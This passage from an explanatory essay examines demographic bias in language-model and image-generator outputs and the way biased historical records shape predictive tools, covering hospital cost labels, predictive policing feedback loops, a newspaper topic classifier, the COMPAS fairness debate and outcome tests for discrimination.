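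Neither exaggeration nor lag can explain why Gemini's engineers were mostly women. Exaggeration would have made fewer than 15% of them women, and engineering has never been a mostly female profession. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that Google trained Gemini to produce more diverse characters and overcorrected. That would fit the OLMo 3 results, where post-training raised the share of women, but comparing finished models cannot confirm it.

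The researchers also tried to separate a general shift across all jobs from exaggeration that grows with the real imbalance. They found some exaggeration in every model, though very little in Gemini. The general shift is less clear. In a typical job, three models overrepresented women by 7 to 11 points when analyzed separately, but the combined estimate for all four models underrepresented them by 6 points. Because of this conflict, the individual results are a safer guide than the combined one.

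On average, the profiles underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Some of the White shortfall comes from how people are counted. American statistics count a person who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, while the models gave fewer than 1% of their characters more than one label. A worker labeled only "Hispanic" is therefore left out of the White total. This difference explains little of the shortfall of Black workers, and it doesn't explain why 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic.

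Models can also erase a real difference. In the occupations with usable figures, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job. Three of the four models typically gave men and women identical salaries, so someone who used these profiles to study pay would miss the gap.

### Images and their captions

Image generators show a different pattern. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using five wordings for each job. On average, the 20 jobs are about half female in the official figures for 2023, but only 24% of the pictures showed women. (The researchers checked the program that classified the faces on only 50 pictures, though errors would have to be very large and one-sided to produce this gap.)

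The pictures showed too few women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, whereas exaggeration would have produced too many women in the female-dominated ones. In the second version tested, 17% of the teachers pictured were women, compared with 74% in reality. Lag is a poor explanation too, because most American schoolteachers have been women for well over a century. The results look more like the tilt toward men in the table. For scientists, where 1% to 18% of the pictures showed women, lag could also contribute, or the generator may be drawing physicists, who are mostly men.

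Newer versions were sometimes worse. The average shortfall of women was 27 points in the oldest version, 31 in the third and 20 in the newest, but the newest drew 98% of its pilots as men, more than earlier versions did. All four are much older than today's best image generators, and a small trial of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs found fewer men, 68.5% against 84.5%.

A shortfall against labour figures doesn't show whether the generator changed what it had learned or copied its training pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared an early version of Stable Diffusion with those pictures directly. For each of 62 occupations, they calculated

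amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in training pictures whose captions name the job. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. Across all the jobs, the average was 12.57 points.

But the training captions differ from the prompts because people often mention a worker's sex when it is unusual, which is the reporting bias described earlier. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that stated the sex, compared with 30% of those showing men. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't state the sex, so its results should be compared with training pictures whose captions don't state it either. Among those pictures, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated images.

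Leaving out captions with gender words reduced the average amplification to 8.66 points. When the researchers also chose the captions closest in wording to the prompts, it fell to 4.35. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing different kinds of text. The remaining 4.35 points may be real amplification or may reflect differences the matching missed.

The pictures are still inaccurate, but this result changes where a developer should look for the cause. Adding pictures with captions like "female engineer" might do little for someone who types only "engineer", while adding pictures of women captioned simply "engineer" could do more.

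### Women who are always younger

A comparison can also cover two traits together, such as age and gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studied nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men in every collection, but American census data since 2009 show no clear age difference between working men and women.

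The researchers compared whole industries because their census tables did not break down single occupations by both age and sex. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's images the men were older. Exaggeration doesn't easily explain this result, because the census shows no difference in that direction to exaggerate. The images could still reflect an earlier period, since the census comparison doesn't go back to the decades when many women left paid work after marrying.

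Part of the pattern comes from whom people photograph. On the film site IMDb, actresses and other famous women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, according to their birth dates. The pictures accurately reflect celebrities' ages but are a poor basis for estimating the ages of other people.

The same link appears in text. In GPT-2 Large, an old language model, the more a social role was associated with men, the more it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87), and eight other models showed similar patterns. Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and this advantage was slightly larger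 for men.

A difference of 1.6 years could be accurate in some of these occupations. Where women have entered a profession recently, as in veterinary medicine, they are younger on average than the men. Checking this would require figures on men's and women's ages in each occupation. Those figures would not determine how to treat an individual applicant, whose age and experience are on the résumé.

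### Talking animals

Some outputs cannot be checked against official statistics. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six models to continue a story in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says "I must go to the river", or to a farm, kitchen or store. No statistics exist on the sex of talking animals, and the sex ratio of real bears is irrelevant to a talking bear in a story.

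In the 23,800 stories, 40.6% of the animals were male and 2.2% were female. The rest were called "it" or "they", or had no pronoun. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-5.1, made 65.2% of its animals male. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that cats, the animals most often female, were female in 7% of stories.

The closest benchmark is what people write. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed almost the same story and made 39.9% of the animals male and 13.4% female. The respondents were readers of an online magazine, so they don't represent the public. Their answers also show how they tend to imagine animals, rather than a fact that a model could get right.

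Neutral language seems to explain only a small part of the shortage of female characters in the stories Finkley and colleagues studied, although they argue that such language, which companies may encourage to avoid bias, ends up erasing these characters. The models avoided a gender in 57% of stories, compared with 47% for people. If the models had divided the remaining animals between male and female in the same proportion as people did, about 11% of all their animals would have been female. Only 2.2% were, because the models chose male 19 times out of 20 when they chose a sex.

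OLMo 3, one of the six models, overrepresented women among its human workers, but at most about 3% of its animals were female. A developer who checked only occupations would conclude that the model favours women. The difference may be because post-training targeted stories about people at work and overlooked animals, but neither study tested this.

Without a true share to compare against, the standard has to depend on what the stories are for. A company could aim to match human writers, avoid gender altogether, or include equal numbers of male and female animals, which is close to what Finkley and colleagues prefer. Under any of these standards, a parent has no reason to object to one story about a male bear. But a child who hears 200 of the model's stories would meet about 81 male animals and four female ones, while 200 stories by the people in the survey would have about 80 male animals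 and 27 female ones.

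## How do past decisions become a model's idea of the truth?

Many predictors learn from records that are by-products of decisions, such as a bank's file of approved and refused loans, a hospital's bills or a police department's log of incidents. Unlike government job statistics, these records were not made to count people, yet training uses whatever they contain as the right answer.

### Learning the loan officers' rule

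Suppose a bank has files on 1,000 past applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 700 people could repay a loan. The bank's officers approved 600 people from group A and 300 from group B. For simplicity, assume that everyone they approved could repay. They therefore refused 100 people in group A and 400 in group B who could have repaid.

The bank now trains a model on these decisions, with "approved" or "refused" as the label. The files contain enough detail for the model to learn the officers' rule, which might be that applicants from group B needed a much higher income. The table compares this model with an ideal one that correctly identifies who can repay.

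| Model | Approves in A | Approves in B | Agrees with the officers | Right about who can repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the officers | 600 | 300 | 100% | 75% |
| Knows who can repay | 700 | 700 | 75% | 100% |

Because the test files also have the officers' labels, an ordinary accuracy test would score the copy at 100% and the ideal model at 75%. A team that made its model fairer to group B would see the score fall and might conclude that it had made the model worse.

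Deleting group membership from the files may not help much. Suppose 90% of group A live in the north of the city and 90% of group B in the south, and the officers ignored the district. They would still have approved 57% of northern applicants and 33% of southern ones, and a model given only the district would learn those rates. The bank could train on repayment instead, but has repayment records only for the people its officers approved.

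The model predicts what the bank's loan officers would have decided. The bank treats that prediction as a description of the applicants when it calls it "creditworthiness" and acts on it.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known example from hiring. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) includes it among tools that learned from past data to determine future outcomes. The chapter adds that such tools create a loop, because their choices become new training data. The loop only forms if an employer keeps using the tool and retrains it on the results, so Amazon's tool is a better example of learning from old decisions than of a loop.

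### When cost stands in for need

The loan label records a judgment about each applicant. A proxy label can mislead even when it records no judgment and every entry is correct.

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

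The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

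The explanation was the label, which was a patient's medical costs in the following year. The software predicted these costs well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, and the researchers suggest other reasons for the lower spending, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

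The software was wrong about health because it tracked a real pattern in spending that was an example of historical bias. Checking how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that even a conventional evaluation of whether cost was a suitable measure would have approved it.

For the first of the study's two estimates of how much the label mattered, the researchers simulated a selection with no health gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a benchmark based on recorded illness, and no new model achieved it.

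For the second estimate, they trained three models the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of those selected | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

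Changing the label from cost to health nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, although none of the models used race. The patients selected using the health label accounted for less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients could still prefer the cost label. Its managers would then have to say that this was their aim, instead of describing the scores as a measure of need.

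Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, which is not detectably different from the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. In the manufacturer's own data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same scores, and the new label reduced that gap by 84%.

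The better label has a similar weakness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The obstacles that keep Black patients' costs down could therefore also keep some of their illnesses out of the records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible labels using as few as 1,024 patient records. Because the method can only help a hospital choose among the labels it already has, it can't provide a measure of need that nobody recorded.

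### Recorded crime in Oakland

A hospital has a bill for every patient it treats, but a crime enters police records only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it. The records therefore depend partly on where officers go, and police departments have used these records to decide where to send officers.

PredPol, an American company, sold software that forecasts where crime will happen. Its published algorithm is based on models of earthquakes and aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for that place, and the increase fades with time. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with Oakland's demographics.

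The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but two areas with mostly poor and non-White residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the places outside them. The algorithm mostly chose locations that were already over-represented in the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the survey suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

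This first result involved no feedback, since the algorithm only passed on the imbalance in the records. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted places and those for other places kept growing.

The 20% was an assumption, and a national survey may not describe Oakland exactly. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use predictions from an actual police deployment. These limits matter less for the first result, because the survey's errors would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

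### The loop, step by step

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple mathematical model to show why such a loop arises. A city has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day works like this:

1. The department draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
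2. The officer goes to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Nothing enters the urn for the area that the officer did not visit, however much crime happened there.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 20 red balls and 10 black ones because officers used to patrol A more. The correct split of patrols would be half and half. In the model, A's long-run share is instead a random draw from a Beta(20, 10) distribution, whose average is two thirds. Past patrols therefore permanently set A's expected share, and the department can't learn that the areas have the same crime rate, however much new data it collects.

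Now suppose that officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the probability that the next new ball is black is

P = 0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B).

When the urn holds equal numbers of each color, P is 52.4%, which is also the correct share of patrols for B. But when black balls reach 52.4% of the urn, P rises to 54.8%. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the existing ones, so B's share of patrols approaches 100%.

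Reaching that limit can take extremely long. With rates as close as these, the number of black balls must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of red to black falls by half. The drift is faster when the crime rates differ more, or when old records lose their influence, as they do in PredPol's algorithm. Ensign and colleagues simulated the second case with Oakland figures by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the model moved toward sending all patrols to the area with more drug use, although that area's correct share was 56.7%.

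They also propose a correction for this. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the department should ignore 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. The extra visits no longer inflate A's record, and in the simulations the model settled near the correct shares. The correction assumes that officers who visit an area find crime in proportion to how much there is. It would not help if officers searched people more aggressively in one area than in the other.

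### Crimes that the public reports

PredPol replied that its product did not work this way. The company said it left out drug crimes because police can enforce those laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Most records of crimes such as burglary start with a call from the public. Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach police records, and officers at the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). If residents call the police about a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, patrols have much less influence on the data.

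Lum, who worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simpler language. That deals with the objection about arrests, but not the one about drug crimes, which seldom have a victim who calls the police.

The urn model partly supports PredPol's reply. Ensign and colleagues added reports from residents, which put balls in the urn for both areas every day, wherever the officer went. When reports and discoveries had equal weight, patrols no longer all ended up in one area. The researchers stress that reports weaken the feedback loop but don't eliminate it. For the two busiest Oakland areas, their formula sends 59.9% of patrols to the busier one instead of 56.7%, an error of about three percentage points. When they simulated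 PredPol's own algorithm, though, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed an experiment with real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions, where software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers received maps of 20 small target areas chosen by either the software or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ detectably between software days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the software's target areas, but so did the opportunities for them. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

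This is good evidence that the software did not make the racial pattern of arrests much worse than the analysts' maps did, but weak evidence that the pattern was fair. The analysts could have had the same bias, which Brantingham and colleagues say their test could not detect. They also had no data on stops and searches. A slow feedback loop would also have been hard to detect, because the two kinds of day alternated at random and any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both.

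Reports from the public can also misrepresent crime, regardless of where police patrol. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites American survey figures showing that victims report 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. The paper also simulates crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey of how often victims in each district went to the police. A model trained only on victims' reports moved its hotspots away from districts with high crime and low reporting, toward districts where people reported more. Residents of the high-crime, low-reporting districts would get too little protection, which is a different harm from the one in Oakland.

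The direction of such errors is hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate, 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other pairs, although one might expect Black Americans to report crimes least often. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each district's reporting with that of similar districts, but states that an unusual pattern does not show how much crime is missing.

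*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary maps of crime hotspots in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. In half of the settings, the data included reports from residents as well as crimes that officers detected. Feedback loops appeared with both methods. PredPol's patrols shifted toward Black neighbourhoods over time when the algorithm learned from aggravated assaults, but toward White neighbourhoods in most settings when it learned from all recorded crimes.

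Semsar and colleagues treated the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so their simulation leaves out the problem seen in Bogotá. The simulation does show that the older method of drawing maps is not a neutral alternative, and that a result from Oakland's drug records can't be carried over to another city or type of crime.

### A newspaper's old categories

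Old decisions about how to sort things can also become a model's labels. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that assigns topics to news stories. It had learned from New York Times articles published from 1987 to 2007 and the topic labels the newspaper's staff had given them. One label was "blacks", a term that now sounds dated. Staff had attached it to 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the collection, perhaps correctly by the standards of the time.

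The researchers used LIME, a method that finds influential words, to see what the classifier had learned from this label. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an article, for example by removing some words, and runs the classifier on each one. If the score for "blacks" tends to fall when "racial" is missing, then "racial" must have raised it. LIME then fits a simple formula to all the results to give each word a weight.

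The researchers tested 20 articles from each of four collections, making 1,000 altered copies of each article. The collections were Times articles with the label, Times articles without it, stories from Black news outlets in April 2023, and stories from national outlets in the same month. All the articles had scored above 0.2, the level at which the researchers' own software displays a label.

The influential words included "racial" and "racism", but also "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". The label had therefore partly come to mark stories about racism and disadvantaged groups in general. Words for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people did not appear, though with 20 articles from each collection this could be chance.

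Bhargava and colleagues also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each collection. Many of those from the labelled Times articles and the national stories of 2023 were about police, courts and discrimination. The top stories from Black outlets covered more varied subjects and scored lower. The classifier seems to recognize the way the Times used to write about Black Americans more easily than the way Black journalists write for their own readers.

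The researchers then chose some recent stories by hand, looking for places where the classifier might fail.

| Story | Score for "blacks" | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| CNN on anti-Asian discrimination during Covid-19 | 0.04 | The classifier treated it as health news |
| Fox News on the same subject | 0.35 | It contains the word "racism" |
| Three stories on the Black Lives Matter movement | 0.65 to 0.77 | They contain the word "Black" |
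| Fox News on the movement's fundraising | 0.02 | It mostly uses the abbreviation "BLM" |

The Fox News story about anti-Asian discrimination got the label because the classifier had learned to connect racism with Black people, whoever the victims were. This error repeats an old habit of news coverage. The fundraising story scored low because the abbreviation came into use after the training articles ended, so the classifier could not have learned it. That error is not evidence of past attitudes. Either error would give a wrong count if a newsroom used the classifier to measure its coverage of Black Americans.

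Six hand-picked stories can show that these errors happen, but not how often. LIME's weights are also approximate, because it treats each word as having a separate effect. To estimate the error rate, a newsroom would first have to agree on what the label should mean now. It could then have people label a random sample of its recent stories and compare their labels with the classifier's.

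## How can predictions be tested when the records are biased?

A newsroom can correct a topic classifier by having people reread some of the stories. Courts and banks usually cannot correct their predictions this way, because nobody can look up a crime that the police never recorded or find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers can still test predictions against flawed records, but each test depends on an assumption about what the records leave out.

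### Calibrated to the wrong thing

A risk score is calibrated by group if, in every group, the outcome happens to 30% of the people with a score of 30%, and likewise for every other score. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why people want this property. Without it, two people with the same score have different true risks depending on their group, so anyone using the score has a reason to treat the groups differently to correct for the error.

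Researchers can only check calibration against the recorded outcome. Baumann simulated a predictor while making one group's labels more and more biased. The predictor stayed calibrated to the biased label but became less and less calibrated to the true one.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who have just left prison, and 300 people in each group commit another crime. Police patrol B's neighbourhoods more, so they arrest 240 of the 300 in B but only 120 of the 300 in A. An "arrest model" gives everyone in A a 12% risk and everyone in B a 24% risk. A "crime model" flags exactly the 300 people in each group who will commit another crime. The table shows what a researcher would find by using rearrest as the label.

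| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest model: predicted risk | 12% | 24% |
| Arrest model: people rearrested | 12% | 24% |
| Crime model: rearrests among flagged people | 40% | 80% |
| Crime model: flags among people not rearrested | 20% | 8% |

The arrest model passes the calibration test perfectly, although it rates B as twice as dangerous as A when the groups are equally dangerous. The crime model makes no mistakes, but it seems to make them when checked against arrest records. A researcher who saw that flagged people in B were rearrested twice as often as those in A might conclude that the crime model underestimated the risk in B.

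When records are biased, giving a model more information can make its predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offences. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, the same person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the address will then be less accurate at predicting crime, even though it predicts arrests more accurately.

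Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also found that, in the simplest case, a model should leave out a feature if, among otherwise similar people, it goes with higher rates of the recorded outcome but lower rates of the true one, or the reverse. They explored this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, but they had to simulate the later crimes because no one knows how many of those people offended again without being caught. So whether a model should use the address depends on a relationship between neighbourhoods and crime that researchers can't learn from arrest records.

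### The argument over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the predictions were right for 59% of White defendants and 63% of Black defendants, but that the types of mistakes differed between the groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups.

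Both of these can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an identity that links four quantities. The base rate p is the share of a group who reoffend. Precision (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the miss rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then

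FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose 500 people in a group of 1,000 reoffend, a base rate of 0.5. A score with a miss rate of 0.35 correctly flags 325 of them. If its precision is 0.6, 40 of every 100 flags are wrong, so it also flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 43%. In a second group of 1,000 with the same precision and miss rate but a base rate of 0.4, the score correctly flags 260 people and wrongly flags about 173 of the 600 who do not reoffend, or 29%. The gap between 43% and 29% comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

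In the Broward County data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Any cutoff that gave high-risk scores the same precision for both groups therefore had to produce unequal error rates. According to Chouldechova, keeping precision equal while lowering the Black false positive rate to the White one would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Using a different cutoff for each group, for example, could have made the error rates much more equal with only a small difference in precision.

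Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar conflict for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin have since shown how large the conflict is. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole,

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(G | Y = 1) − P(G | Y = 0)].

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the score gaps between groups among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the outcome gaps among people with the same score. MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. The term in brackets is one group's share of the people who reoffend minus its share of the people who do not.

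For two equally large groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the bracket is about 0.10. If the MSE is 0.2 and the score is calibrated in both groups, people in different groups with the same outcome must get scores about eight percentage points apart on average. Halving the error would halve that gap. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only turn one kind of unfairness into the other. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the sum, so a low total does not mean every gap is small.

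A longer list of fairness criteria would not settle such disputes either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one, as long as the two groups' data differ. The theorem applies to any difference in the data, including ones nobody would object to. It limits what passing a checklist can prove, but it isn't evidence that a particular model treats anyone badly.

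The larger problem with the COMPAS figures is that they count arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova warns about this and cites federal statistics showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the "false positives" may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch Black and White offenders at different rates, ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's precision are both distorted. The gap between the 51% and 39% rearrest rates could reflect differences in crime, in policing, or in both, and the identity holds in every case.

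Among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the current charge reduced this to 1.72. But a criminal record also depends partly on policing, so neither figure isolates the effect of race.

ProPublica's data also had a simpler fault. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had kept too many reoffenders in the file, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected precision but hardly changed the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people who don't reoffend. ProPublica's main finding, a difference in false positive rates, therefore still held. How much that difference should matter is a moral question that can't be settled by correcting the data.

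### Did one group face a stricter bar?

Before a bank trains a model on its officers' decisions, it may want to know whether the officers held one group to a stricter standard. Comparing approval rates is not enough, because one group may have more applicants who can repay. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often approved applicants from each group repay. If borrowers from one group repay more often than the others, the bank seems to have accepted only that group's safest applicants.

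The outcome test can find discrimination where there is none. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In the first group, half the applicants have a 60% chance and half a 90% chance, so 75% repay on average. In the second group, nine tenths have a 60% chance and one tenth a 90% chance, so 63% repay. The bank applied the same rule to everyone, but the test suggests that the first group faced a stricter bar. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains that the bar determines what happens to applicants close to it, while the average also depends on applicants far above it.

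The test can also miss discrimination. In the earlier loan example, everyone the officers approved could repay, so the success rate was 100% in both groups. But the officers had refused 400 people in group B who could have repaid, compared with 100 in group A.

Gaebler and Goel combine the two comparisons in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024). Their test is positive for discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher success rate. It would be negative in the example with 75% and 63%, because the bank approved everyone in both groups. They proved that a positive result is correct if one group's share of the applicants with a given chance of repayment only rises, or only falls, as that chance increases.

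This condition can fail when applicants are easier to judge in one group than in the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's hypothetical cases, a bank approves every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. It approves 50% of one group, and 62% of those approved repay. It approves 38% of the other group, and 67% of those approved repay. The combined test wrongly indicates that the second group faced a higher bar.

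Simoiu and colleagues describe two even more awkward cases, both about police searches. For searches, a lower success rate suggests unfair treatment, since it means that officers searched people on weaker evidence. In both cases, officers search 71% of red drivers and find something illegal in 39% of those searches, and they search 64% of blue drivers and find something in 44%. In the first case, officers search red drivers who seem at least 30% likely to be carrying something illegal and blue drivers who seem at least 35% likely, so red drivers face the harsher rule. In the second, the threshold is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so blue drivers face the harsher rule. More data on search and success rates alone wouldn't show which case is real.

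Simoiu and colleagues estimated the search thresholds using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. They found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead in practice, not only in theory. But their method has to assume that risk among drivers follows a particular mathematical distribution. Gaebler and Goel criticize this assumption because the results depend on it.

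Gaebler and Goel applied their own test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches. They also checked their condition with data on loans, law students, bail and police searches, and it held approximately in all four. This is encouraging, but the data used for the check were also incomplete. For example, the loan data showed outcomes only for people who had received a loan.

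Police searches suit the outcome test well because a search shows fairly directly whether a driver was carrying anything. The test is harder to apply to hiring. If a company measures success by managers' ratings, and the managers underrate women, then women held to a higher hiring standard might end up with the same average rating as men, and the test would miss the bias in hiring.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

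A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. The company could check repayment records to see whether a model was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but it had no such records for applicants the model would have approved and the officers had refused.

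Suppose a new model would approve 500 people in group B of the loan example, including all 300 whom the officers approved and 200 whom they refused. The 300 repaid, but the 200 have no repayment records because they never received loans. Without further assumptions, the repayment rate for the model's choices could be anything from 60% to 100%.

An American judge often sets bail as an amount of money, and a defendant who can't pay it stays in jail until trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that these decisions hide the outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict. Which outcomes are missing also depends on defendants' wealth as well as the judge's opinion. Recording detained people as having committed no new offence would teach a model that the people judges feared most were harmless. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail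 Decisions* (2026) points out that the other ways of filling in the missing outcomes all depend on assumptions that no one can verify.

### Using lenient judges

Some judges release far more people than others, and in some courts chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Judges in those courts see similar defendants on average, so a lenient judge's cases can show what would have happened to some of the people a strict judge detained if they had been released.

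*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called contraction, which uses differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and let the model pick 20 more to detain. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know whether the remaining 70 offended and can compare them with the 70 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 70 offended, the model chose better than the strict judge. The method doesn't require guessing anyone's outcome, but it can't test a model that releases a larger share of defendants than the most lenient judge does.

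In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimate what the misconduct rate would be if a judge released everyone. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 20%, 23% and 26% of the people they release, extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 29% for all defendants, including those whom every judge would detain. The researchers do this separately for each racial group.

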